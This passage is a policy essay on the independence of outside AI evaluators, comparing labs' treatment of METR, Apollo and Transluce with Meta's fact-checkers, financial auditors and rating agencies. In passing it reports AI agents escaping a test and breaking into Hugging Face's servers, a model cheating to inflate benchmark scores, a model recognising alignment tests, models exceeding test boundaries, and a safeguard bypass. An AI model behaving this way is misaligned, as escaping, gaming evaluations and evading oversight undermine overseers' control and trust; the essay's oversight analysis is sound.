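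Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review but removed nothing from it. It had narrower rights over the November assessment and removed a great deal. The difference probably reflects how much METR had seen, since the October review was relatively lightweight and relied on a single document, while the November assessment drew on extensive internal data. An evaluator with deeper access will handle more secrets, so a heavily redacted report may come from a more cooperative lab. The evaluator's right to say what is missing therefore becomes more valuable as access improves.

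A dispute about one number shows what an evaluator can do with this right. The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company also thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But only someone who had read the private version could have pointed out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe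 from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access also limits what an evaluator's staff can say outside their reports. Under METR's confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, staff may comment on a lab only on the basis of public information. METR also asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no lab is close to a certain capability, except in official communications. They refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and new staff practise answering awkward questions. No lab would hand over an unreleased model without precautions like these. As a result, some of the best-informed people outside the labs can tell the public what they know only through reports that the labs can redact.

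### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on individual employees at AI companies who are willing to help. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic because an Anthropic employee had suggested it. Employees who deal with evaluators need to know how much they may say, and a dispute at OpenAI in October showed what can happen when they and their employer disagree.

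OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it described a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

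ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the different account that the researchers gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

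Both accounts involve employees sharing information, at least partly with outsiders, but they differ over whether the rules allowed it and whether it was the real reason for the firings. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could still tell it something he shouldn't, and a company could use a vague rule to fire people it finds inconvenient. The text of the policy and a general description of what the three shared would help settle the matter, but OpenAI's statement included neither. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still presented the question as unresolved two weeks later.

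Neither account says that METR lost any formal access to OpenAI. But an employee who saw this happen might reasonably copy in a lawyer before answering METR's next question, or not answer it at all. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Clearer written rules on what staff may tell evaluators might have prevented the breach, if OpenAI is right that there was one. But if the researchers are right about the motive, such rules would have protected them only if someone other than OpenAI's management enforced the rules.

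### How Meta closed CrowdTangle

Social media researchers had already learned how easily a company can withdraw access. In 2016 Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, and let journalists, researchers and fact-checkers use it. From 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, used its data to publish a daily list of the links with the most engagement on Facebook, many of them from right-wing commentators. Facebook objected that engagement was a poor guide to what most people saw.

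Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, has some data that CrowdTangle lacked, such as view counts for posts. But researchers have to apply for access, and Meta limited eligibility to academic and non-profit institutions, which shut out most commercial newsrooms. Meta said the new tool gave a fuller picture, which could be true even if the company also wanted fewer embarrassing stories, as its critics thought.

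After Meta shut down CrowdTangle, every post it had tracked was still public, but outsiders no longer had an easy way to see which of millions of posts mattered. Meta did this without cancelling any fact-checking contracts, and people who had never taken its money lost the tool along with those who had. An AI lab could similarly keep offering its models to evaluators but stop letting them see the raw chain of thought.

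In 2023, X ended researchers' free access to its data and began charging prices that many universities could not afford. A rich foundation could have paid those prices, so funding could have restored access. AI labs could likewise charge evaluators to use their released models, but they are unlikely to sell their critics access to unreleased ones.

### Standard terms and legal protection

One remedy is for evaluators to agree on the terms they will accept. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared minimum makes it harder for a lab to pick whichever evaluator asks for least, as banks once did with rating agencies. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. A useful contract would prohibit ending the arrangement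 without announcing it, require a note on every redaction, and guarantee a fixed minimum period of access before launch.

A lab could still refuse to sign, or hire an evaluator that doesn't follow the standard. It could also honour one contract in full and then not offer another. Standard terms would work best if regulators, insurers or large customers ignored evaluations done under weaker terms, because a lab would then gain little from them.

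Good contract terms also don't give evaluators agreed methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing labs is premature because labs rarely make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. On this view, a contract that lets an evaluator publish its verdict while the lab withholds the evidence is of limited use, since other researchers can't examine the reasoning or learn from it. The November assessment of Anthropic came close to this, although METR did describe what was missing.

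Legal protection would help people who test models without a contract. Labs' terms of use commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, so a researcher who does this to find faults may lose their account or be sued. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that labs promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report faults responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because a company can stop research without going to court. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data donated by volunteers. Facebook said they had broken its rules on collecting data.

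Even if both promises became law, a lab could still refuse to give testers anything it doesn't already sell to the public, including unreleased models, versions without safeguards and internal documents. The promises would make it safer to repeat another evaluator's work after a model's release, which is useful when the first evaluator had reasons to go easy on the lab.

### Evaluators inside the lab

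In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By mid-October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

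Giving evaluators an office and a staff account at the company deals well with rationed access. They can follow up on a surprising document the same afternoon, and they don't have to know in advance which questions to ask. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company itself does.

Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. It could also limit what the visitors' accounts can reach, or end the arrangement. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any of METR's authority at its own discretion. The comparison with banks fails here, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so journalists would notice if it ended, whereas nobody would have noticed a company leaving METR's pilot in March. We think this publicity gives METR some protection,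 though less than a law would, and that the protection would weaken if Anthropic reduced the access gradually.

Embedded evaluators' findings are also hard for others to repeat. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If several organisations had staff inside the same lab, they could check one another's work, and removing them all would be more awkward for the lab.

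### A right of access in law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some platform data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and researchers who meet certain conditions can use public data. In October 2025, when the law had been in force for more than a year, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, so the legal right did not bring prompt access. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request for internal data if meeting it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

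Under the EU's AI Act, the European AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. An evaluator it appointed could begin work without the lab's goodwill but would depend on that of the AI Office, which might prefer not to investigate a company whose investment EU member states hoped to attract.

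A lab could still contest the scope of a demand in court, and the case might outlast the model's commercial life. It could keep a model off the European market. It might also argue that the law doesn't cover models it uses only internally, which were the subject of METR's spring report. A legal right would work best for getting an evaluator the model itself and specified documents. It couldn't do much to make staff helpful, because a lab that resented the inspection could have its lawyers answer each of two dozen questions truthfully in a single sentence.

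## Whether the comparison with fact-checkers holds

Fact-checkers lost money when Meta withdrew, and AI evaluators could lose money, access or both if a lab did the same. The argument from fact-checking to AI has four premises: fact-checkers depended on one company, the company could leave with little harm to itself, it left when its interests changed, and evaluators depend on labs in the same ways. Each premise is open to reasonable objections, and one difference between the two fields affects them all.

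### Whose product the checker judges

When Full Fact rated the Toby Carvery post false, the finding embarrassed whoever had made it, and Meta had no particular reason to want a different answer. An AI evaluator, by contrast, judges a lab's own product. If it finds before launch that a model deceives its users, the lab may have to delay the release, pay for more training or explain the problem to customers.

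A lab therefore has more reason than Meta had to care how a check turns out, and OpenAI at least has kept more power over what its checkers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and anything an unreleased model produces is confidential. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Meta, by contrast, did not change fact-checkers' ratings.

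OpenAI published further principles in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that under these principles labs would get time to fix a fault before an evaluator published it, and could request redactions. Software companies often get similar time to fix a security flaw, and the delay can protect users. The delay also lets a lab announce the fault and the fix together.

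The fact-checking case is good evidence of how suddenly a sponsor can stop paying. It is weaker evidence about whether a company that pays a checker distorts the checker's findings, because Meta seldom had a motive to do so. The credit rating agencies before 2008 are better evidence on that question, and so is Meta's Oversight Board, which judges the company's own decisions.

A defender of the comparison could reply that Meta did have a stake in some findings, such as those about politicians with power over it. Whatever its reasons, Meta exempted politicians from the programme, so it never had to decide whether to overrule a rating of a senator's post. A lab could likewise limit what an evaluator examines without overruling its conclusions.

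### One platform and several labs

The first premise is true of fewer fact-checkers than the argument implies. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, about 32 of the 141 participating organisations, less than a quarter, said that Meta provided more than half their revenue. But the argument requires only that a substantial group of checkers depend on Meta, and 32 organisations is a substantial group in a field this small.

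The comparison with AI is harder to defend here, because an evaluator can work with several labs, while no other platform paid fact-checkers on anything like Meta's scale. Competition between labs can also increase evaluators' access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with the same promise.

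However, working with several labs protects an evaluator's income better than it protects the public's knowledge of any one lab. If OpenAI shut METR out, METR's staff could still work with Anthropic, but they would learn little there about OpenAI's next model. By contrast, a fact-checker that replaced Meta's money with a grant could keep checking Facebook posts. If one lab reduced access, others might also do so, particularly if the first suffered no penalty.

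### What labs gain from outside evaluation

Meta could end its American programme cheaply partly because fact-checks did little to improve anything it sold. A lab may have more to lose, since an evaluator can find faults in its main product. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, says that outside assessors bring specialised expertise and fresh perspectives to a lab's own safety work. It describes three uses for them:

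- To confirm a lab's own results, for example by re-running its tests when a model has narrowly stayed below a danger threshold.
- To test the model by different methods, including attacks on its safeguards like those a criminal might try.
- To supply expertise or staff that the lab lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist who can design a realistic test.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that outsiders also protect it against "self-confirmation". One of its examples is gpt-oss, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download and alter. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve, OpenAI trained a more dangerous version of the model. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead. It changed the procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

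OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, gives examples of what evaluators have found:

- METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was roughly 13 hours. It fell to about 6 after people reviewed the model's successes and excluded those it had got by cheating.
- The British government's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied.
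- Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. It still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment.

A lab would probably rather learn such things from an evaluator than from a customer or a criminal. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work by the British institute and its American counterpart led to concrete improvements in the company's systems.

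The playbook also asks evaluators who measure a model's capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. This gives OpenAI some influence over their methods, but the request is defensible because a poor set-up can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

These are the labs' own explanations, and not all of them are reasons to use an outsider. A lab could hire the biosecurity specialist as an employee. Reassurance does call for an outsider, because customers and regulators have little reason to trust a company's approval of its own product. But Meta once valued reassurance too, and cited users' approval of its warnings less than four years before it announced the end of the American programme.

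Outside testing can also create risks for a lab. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. OpenAI concluded that companies and evaluators needed to work together, but a lab that wanted to bring testing in-house could cite the same incidents as a reason.

### Cheaper substitutes

Community Notes made it easier for Meta to leave, because the company could point to a replacement. Labs have possible replacements too.

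One alternative to outside evaluators is testing by a lab's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments don't replace internal safety work, and it allows some open-ended assessments to come from internal assessors who are sufficiently independent of the teams doing the main tests. These assessors know the systems well, and the lab doesn't have to share secrets outside the company. But their employer still controls what they publish and whether they keep their jobs. They can also miss things, as Anthropic's staff did in their first search for cybersecurity incidents.

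Automated testing would save more money. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. A lab could run such a tool on every version of a model during training, which no team of visitors could match. Petri is open source, so it may also help small outside evaluators test released models. But automated scores can mislead. Without human review, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been about twice as high. AI reviewers may become good at this work too, but the public would still have to trust the lab's account of what those reviewers found.

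Labs can also test one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, with some external safeguards relaxed so that they would not interfere with the tests. The Claude models generally did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the two OpenAI models refused less often but made more things up.

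A rival lab has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, and it needs no grant. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Anthropic believed that testing each other's models would help businesses choose between them. But each company knew that the other was testing its models in return, which gave both a reason to be gentle. They also tested only released models, whereas much of what METR examines at Anthropic is unreleased or secret. Anthropic would be unlikely to show OpenAI the evidence that it redacted from METR's November assessment.

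OpenAI also warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. In one test it replayed conversations people had devised to defeat particular OpenAI models, so the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. It said independent evaluators, such as the British and American government institutes, were particularly useful for standardising this kind of work.

None of these substitutes gives the public what a good outside evaluator can. A lab may still use them, since Meta replaced fact-checking in the United States before showing that Community Notes would work as well. The comparison with fact-checking holds fairly well here. In-house testing is probably easier to defend than Community Notes was, because labs already do it and much of it is competent.

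### When a lab's interests change

The third premise, that Meta left when its interests changed, holds under every account of its motives, because in all of them the programme had become less useful to the company. A stronger objection is that the labs' interests have recently favoured more outside evaluation. Altman made his promise after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes public attention at the time as captured by worries about catastrophic risk. Labs that want to calm customers and lawmakers have good reasons to let outside evaluators in.

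But Meta's programme began in similar circumstances. The company launched it a month after the 2016 election, when many people blamed Facebook for spreading false stories, and ended the American part a little over eight years later. The labs' promises of employee-like access date only from September 2026. If public attention moves elsewhere, the labs may decide that outside evaluators are not worth the trouble.

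Outside evaluators also face a commercial pressure that fact-checkers never did. As AI does more of a lab's research, details of how the lab works become more valuable to its competitors, and a thorough evaluator sees more of those details. A lab that sincerely wants outside evaluation could therefore still allow less of it each year.

### Evaluators that take no lab money

The fourth premise is that evaluators depend on labs in the same respects as fact-checkers depended on Meta. This is plainly wrong about income for evaluators that refuse lab money. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and that some decline. The evaluator METR takes no cash from labs. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, is taking no payment from OpenAI for a new assessment, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and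 office space.

These evaluators still depend on the lab's permission. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of the visiting team and will decide whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. The pilot lasts six weeks. Labs mostly take part in outside evaluation voluntarily and can usually stop as freely as Meta ended its American contracts, or more freely if the agreement is about to expire.

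The original conclusion was that evaluators could lose their funding as fact-checkers did unless their money comes from sources other than labs. We think this should be two conclusions. An evaluator that earns much of its income from labs could lose it suddenly, though probably from one lab at a time. An evaluator funded by donations avoids that risk but could still lose its access, and more donations would not restore it.

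The labs seem to recognise the funding problem, at least in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum says the field cannot develop the depth and scale it needs without clear economic models, and it calls for sustainable funding but does not say who should pay.

### Signs of a retreat

If labs began to treat evaluators as Meta treated fact-checkers, there would probably be signs before the money or access stopped. Evaluators might get less time with each model. Labs might let contracts lapse or stop naming evaluators in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A lab could also keep its evaluators but give them less of its work to examine.

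Testing time has shrunk in at least one case. METR complained that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, than it had for earlier models such as o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that OpenAI denied compromising on safety. One case doesn't establish a trend, and METR got much deeper access in some later evaluations.

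Longer access also helps less if it comes too late in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator with two weeks of access during training might therefore learn more about some risks than one with two months at the end.

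OpenAI still names its evaluators. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment for the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, covering deception and sabotage. Lapsed contracts are much harder to observe. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator might not be free to explain what it had lost. Evaluators could make lapses easier to notice by publishing a yearly list of the labs they worked with, as Epoch AI does.

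The clearest warning so far concerns the scope of access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside organisations, whose assignments differ considerably.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
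| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on internal-only models |

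Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

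OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But Apollo's complaints have since become more specific. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

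We would call this a retreat from a promise but not yet from established practice. A year earlier, outside evaluators did not have teams spending months inside OpenAI, and METR's move into Anthropic's offices in October is further evidence that access has increased overall. Meta, by comparison, ended a programme that had run for years. But a lab that narrows its commitments within weeks, while the public is still paying attention, may narrow them further once that attention fades.

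The agreements should make any further narrowing easier to see. According to Mowshowitz's account of Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot. Transluce will report which requests for extra access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. As far as is known, Meta's fact-checkers had no comparable right to publish the terms of their contracts.

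Goodfire's agreement raises a different concern, because the main readers of Goodfire's work are the OpenAI researchers it will be helping. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If a lab bought an evaluator, the evaluator's staff could all keep working, but the public would have one fewer outside checker. Counts of active evaluators should therefore record who owns them.

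Transluce's pilot, which began in December, offers an early test. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, though they have not settled the details. If they follow through, OpenAI's description of the pilot as a starting point will look accurate, but the critics' reading will look better if the second assessment never happens or has the same narrow access.

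## Checkers paid by the company under a legal duty

Meta could end its American fact-checking programme because no American law required it to have one. A company listed on an American stock exchange may dismiss its auditor, but it must then hire and pay another.

A legal duty to pay for audits reduces what a company can gain by dropping an evaluator. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $2 million a year and the evaluator writes a damaging report. If the arrangement is voluntary, the lab can end it, save the $2 million and face no more reports. If the law requires a yearly audit, the lab has to hire another auditor, who may find the same faults. Evaluators as a group keep the income, though the one that wrote the report loses a client.

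A lab that volunteers for outside testing probably hopes to learn something, but a lab that hires an auditor only because the law requires it may look for the firm that will cause the least trouble. A legal duty should secure income for checkers as a group, but its effect on their findings is less clear. Financial auditing provides about ninety years of evidence on both effects.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

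Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to file accounts certified by independent accountants, whom the companies choose and pay. When a senator asked at a 1933 hearing who would audit the auditors, Arthur Carter, who spoke for the profession, said their conscience would.

Enron, a Houston energy trading company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work.

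The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so it would not have broken a limit on fees from one client, such as the British 10% rule. But Enron was one of the most valuable clients of Andersen's Houston office and of the partner who ran the account. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. An email about the meeting mentioned that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work.

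An AI evaluator as large as Accenture could have the same problem, because the team that tests a lab's models might depend on that lab for most of its work even if the evaluator as a whole does not. Revenue concentration is therefore worth measuring for the team as well as the whole evaluator.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm was left.

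When Andersen closed, its clients still had a legal duty to be audited. Most went to the four remaining large firms, which also hired many of Andersen's staff. The duty kept the auditing going, though it didn't save Andersen. When the fact-checker Logically Facts closed, nobody had to replace its work.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left the company-pays model in place but changed the terms:

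- An auditor may not sell a client most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and running the client's internal audit. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
- The partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five years.
- The audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
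- An audit firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.
- A new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which a levy supports, inspects audit firms. It visits those with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

The first rule would have barred much of the consulting that Andersen did for Enron, and the third would have made it harder for Enron's managers to get their way by complaining about Bass. The inspections replaced a system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required a change after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

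The evidence on whether the rules worked is mixed. The number of American companies correcting their past accounts peaked in 2006 and fell by more than half over the next decade. This could mean that audits improved, or that fewer people were finding errors. The Board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figures were 26% and 20%. The Board chooses many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate the problem, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer. But the rates are much higher than one would hope after two decades of inspection.

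Economists have also looked for bias directly, with mixed results. Mark DeFond and two colleagues studied American companies in financial distress just before the Act, and reported in 2002 that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Clive Lennox studied British companies that changed auditors. Earlier studies had found that companies got no better opinions after switching, but Lennox pointed out that a struggling company might have got an even worse opinion by staying. In 2000 he estimated what opinion each company would have received had it made the opposite choice. By this test, companies successfully shopped for favourable opinions.

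The case of the German payments company Wirecard supports both views. EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved its accounts while journalists and investors publicly questioned them. In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported that it could not verify much of the company's supposed income. In June Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Wirecard paid both firms, but KPMG's job was to examine specific allegations, and it had no long relationship to protect or past approvals to defend.

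### Why rating agencies survived 2008

Credit rating agencies are a harder case, because they gave badly wrong ratings to mortgage securities before 2008 and kept their business. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds to test whether it matters who pays. While only Moody's charged companies, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence that a checker's findings can shift when the company being checked pays, though the study covers one type of bond over a few years.

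In 1975 American regulators began using recognised agencies' ratings in rules on what brokers, money-market funds and other investors could hold, or how much capital they needed. An issuer that wanted to sell to those investors had to have a rating, so the rules came close to a mandate even though the law never required most issuers to buy one.

The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Moody's revenue fell by 22% in 2008, mainly because banks had almost stopped issuing such securities, but by 2011 it was higher than before the crisis. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims by the American government and several states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017, but both still dominate credit ratings.

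The mandate only partly explains why the rating agencies have survived. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but the rating agencies' income kept growing. Many pension funds and lenders had written ratings into their own contracts and investment policies, and investors were used to them. A legal requirement to use a checker may create habits that continue after the requirement ends.

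Bias doesn't fully explain the bad ratings either. The agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and many people with no fees at stake made the same mistake. Issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings were much more accurate. Companies with low ratings defaulted far more often than those with high ones, although Lehman Brothers had an A rating until it went bankrupt. One likely reason for the difference is the number of customers. Thousands of companies issue bonds, and few matter much to an agency, but a small group of banks arranged most mortgage securities and could take many deals to another agency. Labs that need audits would be more like those banks, because there are few of them and each would need an audit every year.

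### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act extended compulsory audits to technology companies. Any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with the Act. It must do so "at its own expense", as Google (2025) says in a report on its own audit, and it chooses the auditor.

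The Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars audit fees that depend on the result. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules resemble the ones for financial auditors, but no board inspects the platform auditors' work.

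According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. It has also long audited the accounts of Meta and of Google's owner, Alphabet, so it could lose much more than the DSA fee by annoying either company.

The auditors did report failures. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 19 of the 23 platforms in the second round received a negative overall opinion. For individual obligations, the results looked much better:

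| Opinions on individual obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, describes this as steady improvement, and some of it probably is. But the percentages seem to leave out some of the most contested obligations, because they add up to 100 without including any on which auditors reached no conclusion.

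Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY had skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook because the European Commission was investigating the company. KPMG skipped six in its audit of TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the Act that permits this, and EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully. The policy came from an industry group that includes both firms. Albert suspects the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. As a result, the public got no outside opinion on the duties where a breach was most likely.

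The platforms also strongly influenced the standards. The Act requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, but doesn't define the word. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's definition, under which suspensions start at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the affected country. Holznagel thought this surprisingly lenient. The Commission is partly responsible for the practice. Many auditors and platforms had asked it to drop any suggestion that auditors should replace a platform's criteria with their own, and Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* notes that the final audit rules did so. Still, the public learned Meta's threshold only because of the audit.

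Auditors also did little testing of their own. EY, for example, checked that Facebook sent a receipt after one user complaint. Holznagel found no sign that auditors had submitted large numbers of complaints to see how platforms responded. Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 reports and also found significant problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency.

### X's change of auditor

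In the first round, the social media company X had a less accommodating auditor, FTI Consulting. FTI gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating, and it was the only auditor to give negative opinions on whether a platform had assessed and reduced the risks it posed to society. X had failed to analyse how its recommendation system affected those risks, and could not produce a risk assessment it claimed to have made.

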